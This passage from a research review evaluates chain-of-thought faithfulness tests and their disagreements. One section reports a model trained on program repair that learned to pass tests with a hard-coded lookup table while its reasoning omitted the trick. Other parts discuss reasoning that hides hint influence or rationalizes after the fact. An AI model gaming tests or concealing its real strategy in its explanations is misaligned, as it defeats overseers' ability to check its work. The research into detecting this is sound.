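Chance variation between runs adds to this for every test except CC-SHAP. Parcalabescu and Frank consider CC-SHAP's stability an advantage and attribute it to input contributions that stayed almost the same even when the text changed. That stability is useful if the explanations were equally faithful, but a weakness if they weren't. Admoni and colleagues found that the cosine score barely separates good explanations from bad ones, which suggests that the stability may be a weakness.

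### How closely CC-SHAP tracks the other tests

Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether the individual examples that passed each test had higher CC-SHAP scores. The counterfactual edit test agreed with CC-SHAP most often. Of the 55 combinations of model and task, 23 had a correlation of at least 0.10, which the paper treats as acceptable, and 5 had a correlation of −0.10 or lower. The highest correlation was 0.42, but the average was about 0.07.

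With 100 examples, two unrelated measures will reach a correlation of 0.10 about one time in six, so chance would produce about nine such results among 55. Finding 23 suggests that the two measures are related, but only weakly. The added-mistakes test had the second-highest number of positive correlations with CC-SHAP and also the highest number of negative ones. For GPT-2, many correlations are undefined because the test gave every example the same verdict.

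These correlations all involve CC-SHAP. Correlations between existing tests, such as truncation and filler, would show more directly whether those tests agree, but the paper doesn't report them.

Even tests closely related to CC-SHAP can disagree with one another. Admoni and colleagues calculated contributions with two methods, LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients. LIME hides random parts of the input and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Layer Integrated Gradients tracks how sensitive the output is as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real text. On 10,880 commonsense questions, the two methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20 percent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 percent. Two random rankings would on average produce the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

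Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, made a similar comparison using features inside the model. They ran five models with and without a chain of thought and selected cases where both runs gave the same answer. They then measured how similar the active features were in the two runs, and how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the shared features. Cases with above-median similarity had an above-median fall 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two measures were unrelated. Even inside the model, similarity was therefore a poor guide to whether the shared features affected the answer.

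Different ways of scoring the same edit agree much better. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three measures of how much an edit to the reasoning changed the answer correlated with one another at 0.67 or higher for every type of edit. The choice of edit therefore seems to matter more than the formula used to measure the change. But for tests that check whether an explanation mentions a hint, Young found that the method of detecting mentions could change both the scores and the ranking of models.

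### Training on one test and scoring on another

A correlation shows whether two tests give high scores to the same existing explanations. If the tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

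Their framework, FaithMATE, works as follows:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. The researchers score them with one test and select the best and the worst.
3. They train the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst.
4. They score the trained model's new chains with that test and with the others.

They used three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and two datasets, OpenBookQA (science questions) and LogiQA (logic problems). They scored four of the six tests (truncation, added mistakes, filler and paraphrasing) by the change in the answer's probability. The fifth was CC-SHAP, which they used only for evaluation because it requires so much computation. The sixth, which they call parametric, makes the model forget the knowledge in one reasoning step at a time and counts the steps whose removal changes the answer. They left out the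 biasing-features test because its results depend on how one detects whether the model acknowledges the hint.

Among the four tests that edit the reasoning, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Chance alone would produce about 36 on each dataset. The tests seem to have something in common, but a gain on one does not reliably bring a gain on another. The counts include many gains of only about 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

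The clearest conflict was between added mistakes and paraphrasing. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, including all 6 on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores better on the paraphrase test when its answers stay the same and better on the other three when they change, which also fits the older results. When they combined a Llama model trained on truncation with one trained on filler, the truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38. The paraphrase score, for which 0 is ideal, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

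Some of the shared gains may have little to do with faithfulness. On OpenBookQA, every trained model also answered more questions correctly. Training could have made the models more confident, and an answer's probability can drop further after an edit if it starts at 0.9 than if it starts at 0.5. Training the same models on randomly chosen chains would help show how much of the improvement comes from the training itself.

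Sun and colleagues also conclude that training on the parametric test carries over more consistently than training on the other tests, but this advantage disappears when a model left out of one count is included. Training on the parametric test improved scores on the other tests in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, or 85 percent overall. Training on one of the other tests improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases, or 83 percent. The 23 of 25 leaves out one version of Llama because it performed exceptionally badly, while the 40 of 48 includes it. Adding that version back lowers the 85 percent to 80 percent, or 48 of 60 cases.

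CC-SHAP usually rose as well, whichever test the researchers trained on. They present this as extending the "moderate correlation" that Parcalabescu and Frank found between CC-SHAP and the tests that use edits, but "moderate" overstates a correlation that averaged 0.07 with the test CC-SHAP matched best. The scores also differed greatly between studies. In the Comparative Consistency Bank, no model averaged above 0.35 on any task. In the FaithMATE experiments, Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.98 on LogiQA, while Admoni and colleagues' version of the cosine score gave the same model 0.08 on commonsense questions. A score of 0.98 does not mean "98 percent faithful", and it is not comparable with the older scores because the tasks, types of explanation and methods of calculating contributions all differ.

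One example shows how several scores can rise together without better evidence of faithfulness. A Qwen model had to choose which wheel would stop a car fastest, and chose the one with wet brake pads. Its original reasoning favored dry pads, which weren't an option. After training, the model wrote that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent. That claim is false, and Sun and colleagues count the answer as wrong, but the reasoning now supports the answer. The truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 and the filler score from 0.21 to 0.65. The new reasoning may well have influenced the answer more than the old reasoning did, but neither score measures whether the new reasoning accurately describes how the model came to favor wet pads.

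### What follows from disagreement

Parcalabescu and Frank write that their comparison "challenges the commonly-held opinion that the existing tests measure faithfulness". It does challenge the idea that the tests are interchangeable, because if two tests rank the same models in opposite orders, they can't both be good measures of one property. Researchers who report a single score as "faithfulness" should therefore explain why they chose that test.

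Some of the tests may still be valid despite disagreeing. Truncation could be a good measure of whether a model uses its reasoning even if paraphrasing is a poor one. The tests could also measure different parts of faithfulness. An explanation can influence the answer without mentioning the answer's causes, so a test of influence and a test of whether the causes are mentioned should sometimes disagree when both work perfectly.

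If consistency is necessary for faithfulness, as Parcalabescu and Frank hold, the different pass rates aren't surprising. A faithful explanation would have to pass every valid test, while an unfaithful one could pass some and fail others. The share of faithful explanations could then be no higher than the lowest pass rate, which is about 1 percent for Llama 2 7B's chains of thought on e-SNLI. But this limit depends on faithful explanations never failing the test, and they can fail for several reasons.

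If the tests' widely different scores show that the tests don't measure faithfulness, they show equally well that the tests don't measure a single property called self-consistency. Parcalabescu and Frank could reply that self-consistency takes many forms, since an answer can agree with an earlier answer, with an explanation or with an edited chain of thought, but a defender of the tests can also say that faithfulness takes many forms. The case for calling them self-consistency tests therefore has to rest on the argument that they never compare an explanation with the process inside the model, and that argument would be just as strong if all the scores agreed.

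Even if the tests had agreed, that wouldn't have shown they were valid, because they could all respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as the model's confidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure how far the tests agree under training and don't establish that any of them is valid. Zaman and Srivastava tested validity more directly by running CC-SHAP and several competing tests on pairs of explanations built so that one is faithful and the other is not.

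## Whether the tests recognize explanations known to be unfaithful

Researchers can check whether a faithfulness test works by running it on explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. An ordinary model's explanations aren't labeled this way, but researchers can try to create labeled examples by controlling the reason for an answer. Zaman and Srivastava do this by changing which claims a model treats as true.

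### Two models that say no for different reasons

The experimenters edit two copies of a model so that, for example, one gives Berlin as the capital of France and the other gives London. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. The reverse holds for the explanation that cites London.

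The experimenters then take one version, say the Berlin one, and score both explanations with the same faithfulness test. If the test works, the Berlin explanation should get the higher score. *Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which this happens:

*D*(*F*) = (1/|*Z*|) Σ **1**[*F*(faithful explanation) > *F*(unfaithful explanation)]

Here *F* is the test's score and *Z* is the set of pairs. If the faithful explanation scores higher in 70 out of 100 pairs, *D* is 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5 if there were no ties.

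The measure comes from earlier work on heat maps, which used random importance scores as the unfaithful explanations. This doesn't work for text, because random words don't make a credible explanation. Editing the model solves this problem, because the unfaithful explanation is then a fluent sentence that would be right for the other version of the model.

For most of their experiments, Zaman and Srivastava used in-context editing, which states the new fact at the start of the prompt and asks the model to use it. They also tried MEMIT, a method that alters the weights where the model appears to store a fact. They built four tasks:

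- **Fact-checking.** The question is whether Rihanna is a singer. One version of the model learns that she is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer. (Lawyers can sing, so the expected "no" depends on the model treating the new fact as a replacement.)
- **Analogy.** Athens is to Greece as Paris is to (A) Tonga or (B) France. In one version both cities are capitals. In the other, one of the countries has a different capital, so the model can reach "France" only because each city is in its country.
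- **Object counting.** The question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2, and it stays 2 if the model learns that countertops are fruits and grapes are furniture.
- **Multi-hop reasoning.** The question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. One version learns that Khan had seven children, the other that he had eleven. The two explanations share most of their steps and differ in a single number.

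### The scores

The table shows the diagnosticity of each test in the preprint's main experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. The first three rows are tests of post-hoc explanations, and the rest are tests of chains of thought.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
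| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edit | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Added mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
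| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No test scored significantly above 0.5 for both models on every task. On fact-checking, the filler test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 for Qwen but only 0.280 for Gemma. The paraphrase test varied less and scored significantly above chance in 5 of its 8 measurements, but its highest score was 0.609. Even then, it rated the wrong explanation higher, or rated the two equally, in about four pairs out of ten.

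On multi-hop reasoning, no test scored significantly above chance, partly because that task has only 200 questions. With so few, a score has to reach about 0.56 or 0.57 to be significant. With 1,000, as in the analogy and counting tasks, about 0.53 is enough, and the paraphrase test's 0.535 for Gemma would have been significant. Two later runs on multi-hop reasoning did produce significant scores. The paraphrase test scored 0.615 on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and CC-SHAP scored 0.575 when Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own explanations.

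### Why some tests score almost zero

The formula counts a pair as correct only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss. The near-zero scores of the counterfactual edit and simulatability tests could therefore come from ties rather than from consistently favoring the unfaithful explanation. For example, if a test ties on 98 of 100 pairs, favors the faithful explanation once and favors the unfaithful one once, its diagnosticity is 0.01. If each tie counted as half, it would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

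These two tests almost inevitably produce ties. In the main experiment, the explanations were written in advance and not by the model under test. They won't contain an adjective that the experimenters later insert at random, so both explanations get the same result on the counterfactual edit test whether or not the answer changes. The simulatability test measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. Both explanations support the same answer, so either one should lead to the same prediction.

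The 0.5 baseline is also wrong for yes-or-no tests. If a test passes explanations at random with probability *p*, the chance that it passes the faithful one and fails the unfaithful one is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Zaman and Srivastava also scored the tests of reasoning in yes-or-no form. They count the paraphrase test's score of 0.278 on fact-checking for Qwen as a poor result, but it is slightly above the highest expected score for a random test.

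In the study, graded scores, which record how far the answer's probability moves, always gave higher diagnosticity than yes-or-no verdicts. For the filler test on fact-checking, diagnosticity rose from 0.008 to 0.824. The tie rule makes this gap look much larger than it is, although a graded score does contain more information, and a test that can't separate two explanations is of little use for choosing between them.

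Ties matter less when researchers average over many answers. *CASE* (2026), for example, uses the filler test on 500 examples and reports the share of answers that change. This share turns yes-or-no verdicts into a graded score for a whole model, which may still be informative even if the test has low diagnosticity for single pairs.

### Whether the labels are right

The benchmark also depends on the edits working. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how predictable each explanation was for the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. They suggest that the new facts in the analogy task conflicted with widely known ones.

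If an analogy edit fails, the model may still be reasoning from capitals, in which case the explanation labeled unfaithful is the better one. Such errors can make a good test look bad. If a test favors the truly faithful explanation in a share *a* of pairs, and a random share ε of pairs have their labels swapped, its measured diagnosticity is

*a*(1 − ε) + (1 − *a*)ε

A test that is right 90 percent of the time would score 0.78 if 15 percent of the labels were swapped, and 0.42 if 60 percent were. Another weakness of the analogy task is that the faithful explanations all follow one template ("Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece") and the unfaithful ones all follow another. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen may reflect that difference in wording, so the analogy results are best set aside.

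In-context editing creates a different problem. It puts the new fact in the prompt, so the faithful explanation largely repeats part of the prompt. The experimenters also kept that part fixed during every test. If they did so for CC-SHAP, the method never measured the contribution of the one sentence that distinguishes the two versions of the model, and scores near 0.5 would be unsurprising.

Unlike in-context editing, MEMIT doesn't put the fact in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava report that scores under the two editing methods correlate at 0.91 on fact-checking and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But most of that correlation comes from the simulatability and counterfactual edit tests, which score near zero under both methods. Across the other six rows of the table, the correlation is about −0.37. The filler test's score falls from 0.824 to 0.459 with MEMIT, and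 to 0.475 with in-context editing and explanations written by the model.

The labels are harder to defend for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations, because the experimenters score a chain of thought by placing it before the answer. If the Berlin version reads "London is the capital of France, not Paris" and then answers "no", the sentence about London may have contributed to that answer. If it did, a test that measures whether the model relies on its reasoning should score the explanation highly, even though it misstates the fact that the experimenters planted.

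The filler test can score an unfaithful explanation higher than a faithful one. Both explanations in a pair are tested on the same model and question, and the dots have no content, so the scores differ mainly in how far each explanation moves the answer's probability in either direction. Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.90 with dots. The faithful explanation raises it to 0.95 and scores 0.05, while the unfaithful one contradicts the prompt, lowers it to 0.70 and scores 0.20.

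This would tend to happen when a model is already confident before it reads any explanation, and may be why the filler test did poorly on chat models. Gemma-2-9B was a chat version, but the main Qwen model appears not to have been. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B got 0.299 on fact-checking, much closer to Gemma's 0.280 than to 0.824. On object counting, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen chat model got 0.084 with the filler test and 0.936 with the paraphrase test. The filler test counts a changed answer as evidence of faithfulness, while the paraphrase test counts an unchanged one, so both figures could result from answers being more stable after a faithful explanation.

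### What the pairs can and cannot show

Parcalabescu and Frank's argument concerns models that behave alike but work differently, whereas the Berlin and London versions behave differently. If asked "Is London the capital of France?", one should answer yes and the other no. A test of what each explanation implies about related questions, as in the NSG experiments, could use this difference. The benchmark's simulatability test can't, because it covers only the answer to the original question.

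The check on the edits used only the probabilities that a model gives to text, and it picked out the faithful explanation in nearly every fact-checking pair, which none of the faithfulness tests did. The comparison favors the check because the faithful explanation echoes the prompt, but the result again shows that the outputs contained the information needed to tell the two explanations apart.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a version of Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that includes this qualification. If a faithful and an unfaithful mechanism respond identically to every intervention in some family, a detector that uses only those responses must give them the same score. The theorem does not cover interventions outside that family. For example, two versions of a model could respond alike to inserted adjectives and rows of dots, but differently to a question about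 London.

Zaman and Srivastava's results therefore don't show that outputs carry no information about faithfulness. The near-zero scores don't show that the counterfactual edit and simulatability tests favor false explanations, and the ranking of the other tests changes with the model and the editing method. Their broader finding still holds. On fact-checking, where the edits seem to have worked best, the graded tests' scores still ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and researchers can't rely on any of these tests to decide which of two explanations to believe.

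### Other ways to obtain labels

Mohammad and colleagues call a chain of thought truly faithful if the computation it describes produces the answer, and unfaithful if the answer comes from something it omits. They write that nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to approximate it, either by constructing cases or by asking experts to review them. One way to construct an unfaithful case is to add a cue that determines the answer but that the reasoning doesn't mention. Even then, calling the reasoning unfaithful is open to dispute, because *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the absence of hint words doesn't by itself prove unfaithfulness.

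Mohammad and colleagues also admit that their audit is limited because annotators can't check whether altering a chain of thought, for example by paraphrasing it, changes the mechanism behind the answer. The annotators check that the chain of thought's label should stay the same. They agreed well with one another (a kappa of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement doesn't show that they were right about what happened inside the model.

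Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, constructed tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate computations must have taken place. As an invented example, suppose a model has a table that assigns a random code word to every number, and has to give the code word for 36 + 59. If it gives the right word, it must have arrived at 95. A chain of thought that says the sum is 85 and then gives the word for 95 misreports that step. Labeling it unfaithful is a judgment about the model's process, even though it is based on the output, because the task leaves no other likely way to get the word. The output doesn't show how the model got to 95, so it couldn't be used to check whether the model carried a 1.

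Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labeled chains of thought from 13 tasks and 10 models. They scored each metric by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faithful chain above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Chance is 0.5, as with diagnosticity, but AUROC normally counts a tie as half. Most metrics were close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains reached 0.70, and a different one reached 0.59 for single steps. Neither performed as well in other settings, and both required a lot of computation.

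These results support Zaman and Srivastava's broader finding without relying on edited facts or their tie rule. They also count against the view that the tests measure faithfulness well and have merely been evaluated unfairly. However, as Sun points out, such benchmarks define ground truth only for particular tasks and constructions. A task has to be unusual for its output to reveal how the model computed it, so a metric could do better or worse on ordinary questions.

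Expert review can label unfaithfulness in more ordinary reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) evaluated eleven detection methods, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, 2026) used the benchmark's human annotations to audit behavioral detection. When the model's answer was correct, behavioral metrics separated faithful reasoning from post-hoc rationalization moderately well, scoring 0.63 to 0.67 (presumably AUROC), while a language model acting as judge scored 0.830. When the answer was wrong, no behavioral metric was detectably better than chance, and the judge's score fell to 0.679. Most of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers, which is where an auditor would most need the metrics to work.

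Angdembay also compared induced unfaithfulness with unfaithfulness labeled by annotators. Seven models followed instructions to choose an answer first and then write reasoning for it, which should make the reasoning post-hoc. The signals that identified these chains did not transfer to the annotated ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. Signals from cases where an unmentioned hint had changed the answer did transfer, but only for some models and data sources. Either instructed rationalization differs from the kind that arises on its own, or the annotators, who had to judge faithfulness from the outside, were labeling something else. In both cases, success on one set of labels is weak evidence of success on another.

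### Following the information

Jia and colleagues check their metrics against a comparison between whole models instead of labeled pairs. They count reasoning as unfaithful if information reaches the answer directly from the prompt instead of passing through the chain of thought, and they measure the three properties they distinguish:

| Property | What it means | How they measure it | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
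| Sufficiency | The chain determines the answer | Another model's uncertainty about the answer after reading only the chain | Lower |
| Completeness | The prompt adds little once the chain is known | Direct effect of the prompt on the answer | Lower |
| Necessity | Changing the chain changes the answer | Effect of the chain on the answer | Higher |

Sufficiency is the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*), where *A* is the answer and *C* the chain. It is 0 if the chain fully determines the answer. For the other two properties, Jia and colleagues use two kinds of measurement. Only one of them always requires access to the tested model's internals.

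The first kind measures completeness by stopping the answer from drawing directly on the prompt and calculating how far the answer's probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures necessity by blocking the chain instead. If the model's weights are unavailable, an open-source model can read the same prompt, chain and answer in its place, though the result is only a proxy. The second kind needs the model itself because it uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the chain and 2 for the answer itself, the direct effect is the prompt's share of the total, 2/10 = 0.2, and the necessity is the chain's share, 6/10 = 0.6.

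To validate these metrics, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B hard science questions with hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of these cases for Qwen and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek, so a good metric should rate Qwen as more faithful. The entropy and gradient metrics rated Qwen higher, but the blocking version of necessity rated DeepSeek significantly higher, and the researchers consider it unreliable on its own.

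Another fault of the blocking version of completeness is that it depends on how certain the model is. The researchers noticed this in a model whose answers had become almost deterministic after training. In an invented example with two possible answers, if blocking the prompt moves the probability of one answer from 0.50 to 0.40, the divergence is about 0.02. If it moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.89, the divergence is about 0.08. Both changes are 10 points, but the metric is about four times as large for the more confident model. A higher value could therefore mean that the model bypasses its reasoning more, or only that it is surer of its answers. The gradient version varied more smoothly with certainty.

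This validation is weaker than one with labeled explanations. It compares only two models, which also differ in size and training, so a metric could rank them correctly by responding to a difference other than faithfulness. The two gradient metrics are shares of the same total, and when one rises the other tends to fall, so they don't confirm each other independently. The criterion is also a mention test, and as Young showed, the choice of classifier can change which model looks more faithful.

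Another experiment by Jia and colleagues has a more secure criterion for unfaithfulness, because the model's answer shows what it did. They trained Gemma 3 4B to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing a set of visible tests. The model learned to cheat by listing the expected results in a lookup table. The table appears in the finished program, so reasoning that describes an ordinary bug fix has left out the strategy. After standard training, the reasoning almost never mentioned the table. With three of four modified training methods, it did so much more often, and the same three reduced the prompt's direct effect, as measured by gradients.

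The modified methods were designed to make answers depend less directly on the prompt, so the improvement in the gradient metric partly reflects their design. But none of them rewarded the model for mentioning the lookup table, and mentions still increased for the same three methods. This is some evidence that the metric tracks whether reasoning discloses a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is as easy to recognize as this one.

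## What evidence from inside the model has established

If a model mentions the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's, it can be right about what influenced it without drawing on the process that produced its answer. Its report would be accurate but not "grounded" as Atkinson and colleagues use the word. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

They call accuracy "faithfulness" but measure it by comparing a model's reports with its choices. Both are outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank would call the result self-consistency. Grounding is a claim about causes inside the model, so it is the property for which internal evidence should matter most.

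### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might have to choose between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other features. Each character has a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for every feature, and the right choice is the product with the higher score:

*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

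Here *p*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i*, *x*ᵢ is the product's value for that feature, and min and max are the ends of the feature's range. For example, Gregor's weights might be −100 for noise, 40 for price and 0 for everything else. A machine 20 percent of the way up the noise range and 50 percent up the price range scores −20 + 20 = 0. A machine at 60 and 90 percent scores −60 + 36 = −24, so Gregor should choose the quieter one. Because the weights are random, a character may like high prices, and common sense doesn't help in guessing the weights.

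The training data contained choices but not the hidden weights. After training, the experimenters estimated which weights best fit the model's own choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. Decision performance is the correlation between the hidden weights and the estimated weights. Report accuracy is the correlation between the estimated weights and the weights the model reported.

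| Point in training | Decision performance | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model chose well but described its preferences badly. By checkpoint 3000, its choices were slightly better and its descriptions were much better, although nobody had trained it to describe its preferences. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their descriptions stayed inaccurate.

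To find out what had changed, the experimenters removed the newly trained weights layer by layer. The later checkpoint responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the other one. The experimenters hypothesize that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing verbalization machinery to use it.

The experimenters tested this on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. Its reports were poor when they trained all the layers and much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. When they trained only later layers, report accuracy was around zero or negative. Because they controlled where the model could store the preferences, this is good evidence that the location affects report accuracy.

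### Shared weights as a sign of grounding

Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding in 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but the accurate reporter started from checkpoint 3000 and the inaccurate one from checkpoint 1000.

The experimenters gradually switched on the newly trained weights and tracked how the model's predictions changed, to measure how much each part of the model contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which they call attribution similarity. It averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choosing also peaked there in the accurate reporters, but peaked at layer 49 in the others. Calculating this score doesn't require reading the reports, so it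 would work even if the model wrote in a code.

These contributions are estimates, and such estimates can be badly wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies attribution patching, which approximates activation patching with less computation by predicting the effect of a change from the slope at a single point. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, which the slope doesn't capture.

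Atkinson and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over seven steps between "off" and "on". With one step, the gap between accurate and inaccurate reporters is only 0.06, and its 95 percent interval includes zero. With four or more steps, the gap stays between 0.26 and 0.31.

The experimenters also checked the estimates with an intervention called cross-task patching. They ranked each model's new weight matrices by their contribution to one task, switched on only the top-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. Accurate reporters recovered a given share of the full effect with one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as inaccurate ones. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores alone because the experimenters measured what the selected weights did.

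### How far the result carries

The method can distinguish groups of models but not individual models. Attribution similarity had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate reporters. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one accurate reporter in six would score below the inaccurate reporters' average. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat a low score as weak evidence against a report.

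Every accurate reporter in the 32 pairs had started from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier checkpoint, so the higher similarity might come from something else that changed with longer training. Another analysis avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the model at checkpoint 1000. The correlation between attribution similarity and report accuracy was 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. Similarity accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the experimenters call the result "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

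The setting is also narrow because each preference is a simple weighted sum of five features, and the experimenters trained small add-on weights instead of the whole model. They repeated the layer analysis on a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters and again found that the accurate reporter stored preferences early, but the similarity results come only from Qwen.

The reports also concern standing preferences, whereas someone who asks why a model chose Venus wants to know about one decision. The model described a character's tastes in a conversation where it had made no choice, so the shared weights show only that choosing and reporting draw on a common source. A model could correctly report that it tends to defer to experts and still be wrong about whether it did so this time.

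A deeper difficulty is that there are no known correct answers for grounding either. The experimenters knew which models reported accurately, but not which accurate reports were grounded. They raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model that reports accurately through some unrelated mechanism, and suggest that some of the models that reported accurately but had low similarity might be examples. They can't confirm this, because they had only behavioral labels to check the measure against.

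### Reports of a planted internal change

One way to get a better label is to plant the cause inside the model. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labeled words. In some runs, they added an activation pattern associated with a concept at one of the words. The model had to give the label of the affected word, or answer "none". The text was the same with and without the added pattern, so the model could not find the answer by reading the prompt.

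| Model | Right word named after a change | "None" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10 percent of the time. The models scored below that when the experimenters added random patterns of the same size, so a disturbance of the same strength isn't enough to produce correct answers. Accuracy was also low when the experimenters wrote the concept's name into the prompt without changing any activations.

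Zou and colleagues then traced the reports to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 heads, about 3 to 4 percent of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. Redirecting those heads to a different word made that word the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

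This is better evidence of grounding than a similarity score, because the experimenters knew the cause of the report, found part of the route from the cause to the report, and changed the report by interfering with that route. But the models were answering a direct question about their activations, and the experimenters kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Performance also depended on details such as the labels. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13 percent of the runs where nothing had changed. Noticing a planted disturbance doesn't show that a model uses a similar ability when it explains an ordinary answer.

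### Looking for the expert's influence on the explanation

In Eftekharizadeh's study, ordinary post-hoc explanations seldom credited the expert whose opinion had swayed the answers. The model that mentioned the expert most often did so in 6.4 percent of cases. A search of 8,464 explanations found only eight mentions that the original count had missed. In seven of those, the explanation was cut off at its 48-token limit just before naming the expert.

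Eftekharizadeh held the answer fixed and changed which option the expert recommended, to test whether the expert's view shaped the explanation without appearing in it. In the planet example, the model is asked why it chose (A), once when the expert favored (A) and once when the expert favored (C). In one measurement, the probabilities for the explanation's next word shifted slightly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.074. Outputs alone can therefore show that the expert's recommendation has some effect on the explanation, but not whether the explanation reuses what the model computed when it answered or the model reads the recommendation again.

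Researchers commonly offer three kinds of internal evidence for such reuse. Eftekharizadeh argues that each could be explained without the expert's choice playing any part, so each needs a control that tests for that alternative explanation.

| Evidence | Favorable result | Innocent reading | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for any fluent text | Other components of the same kind, from the same layers |
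| Transport | Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run where the expert chose another option |
| Recoverability | A direction in the activations reveals the expert's choice | The model stores the choice there without using it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

**Attribution.** In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components had recovered 91 percent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random sets of components did. For the cue's effect on the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on another, which was below the minimum of 2 set in advance. Attribution can also miss a real pathway. When Eftekharizadeh scored the same effect on the answer over the whole text instead of at one position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to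 1.28.

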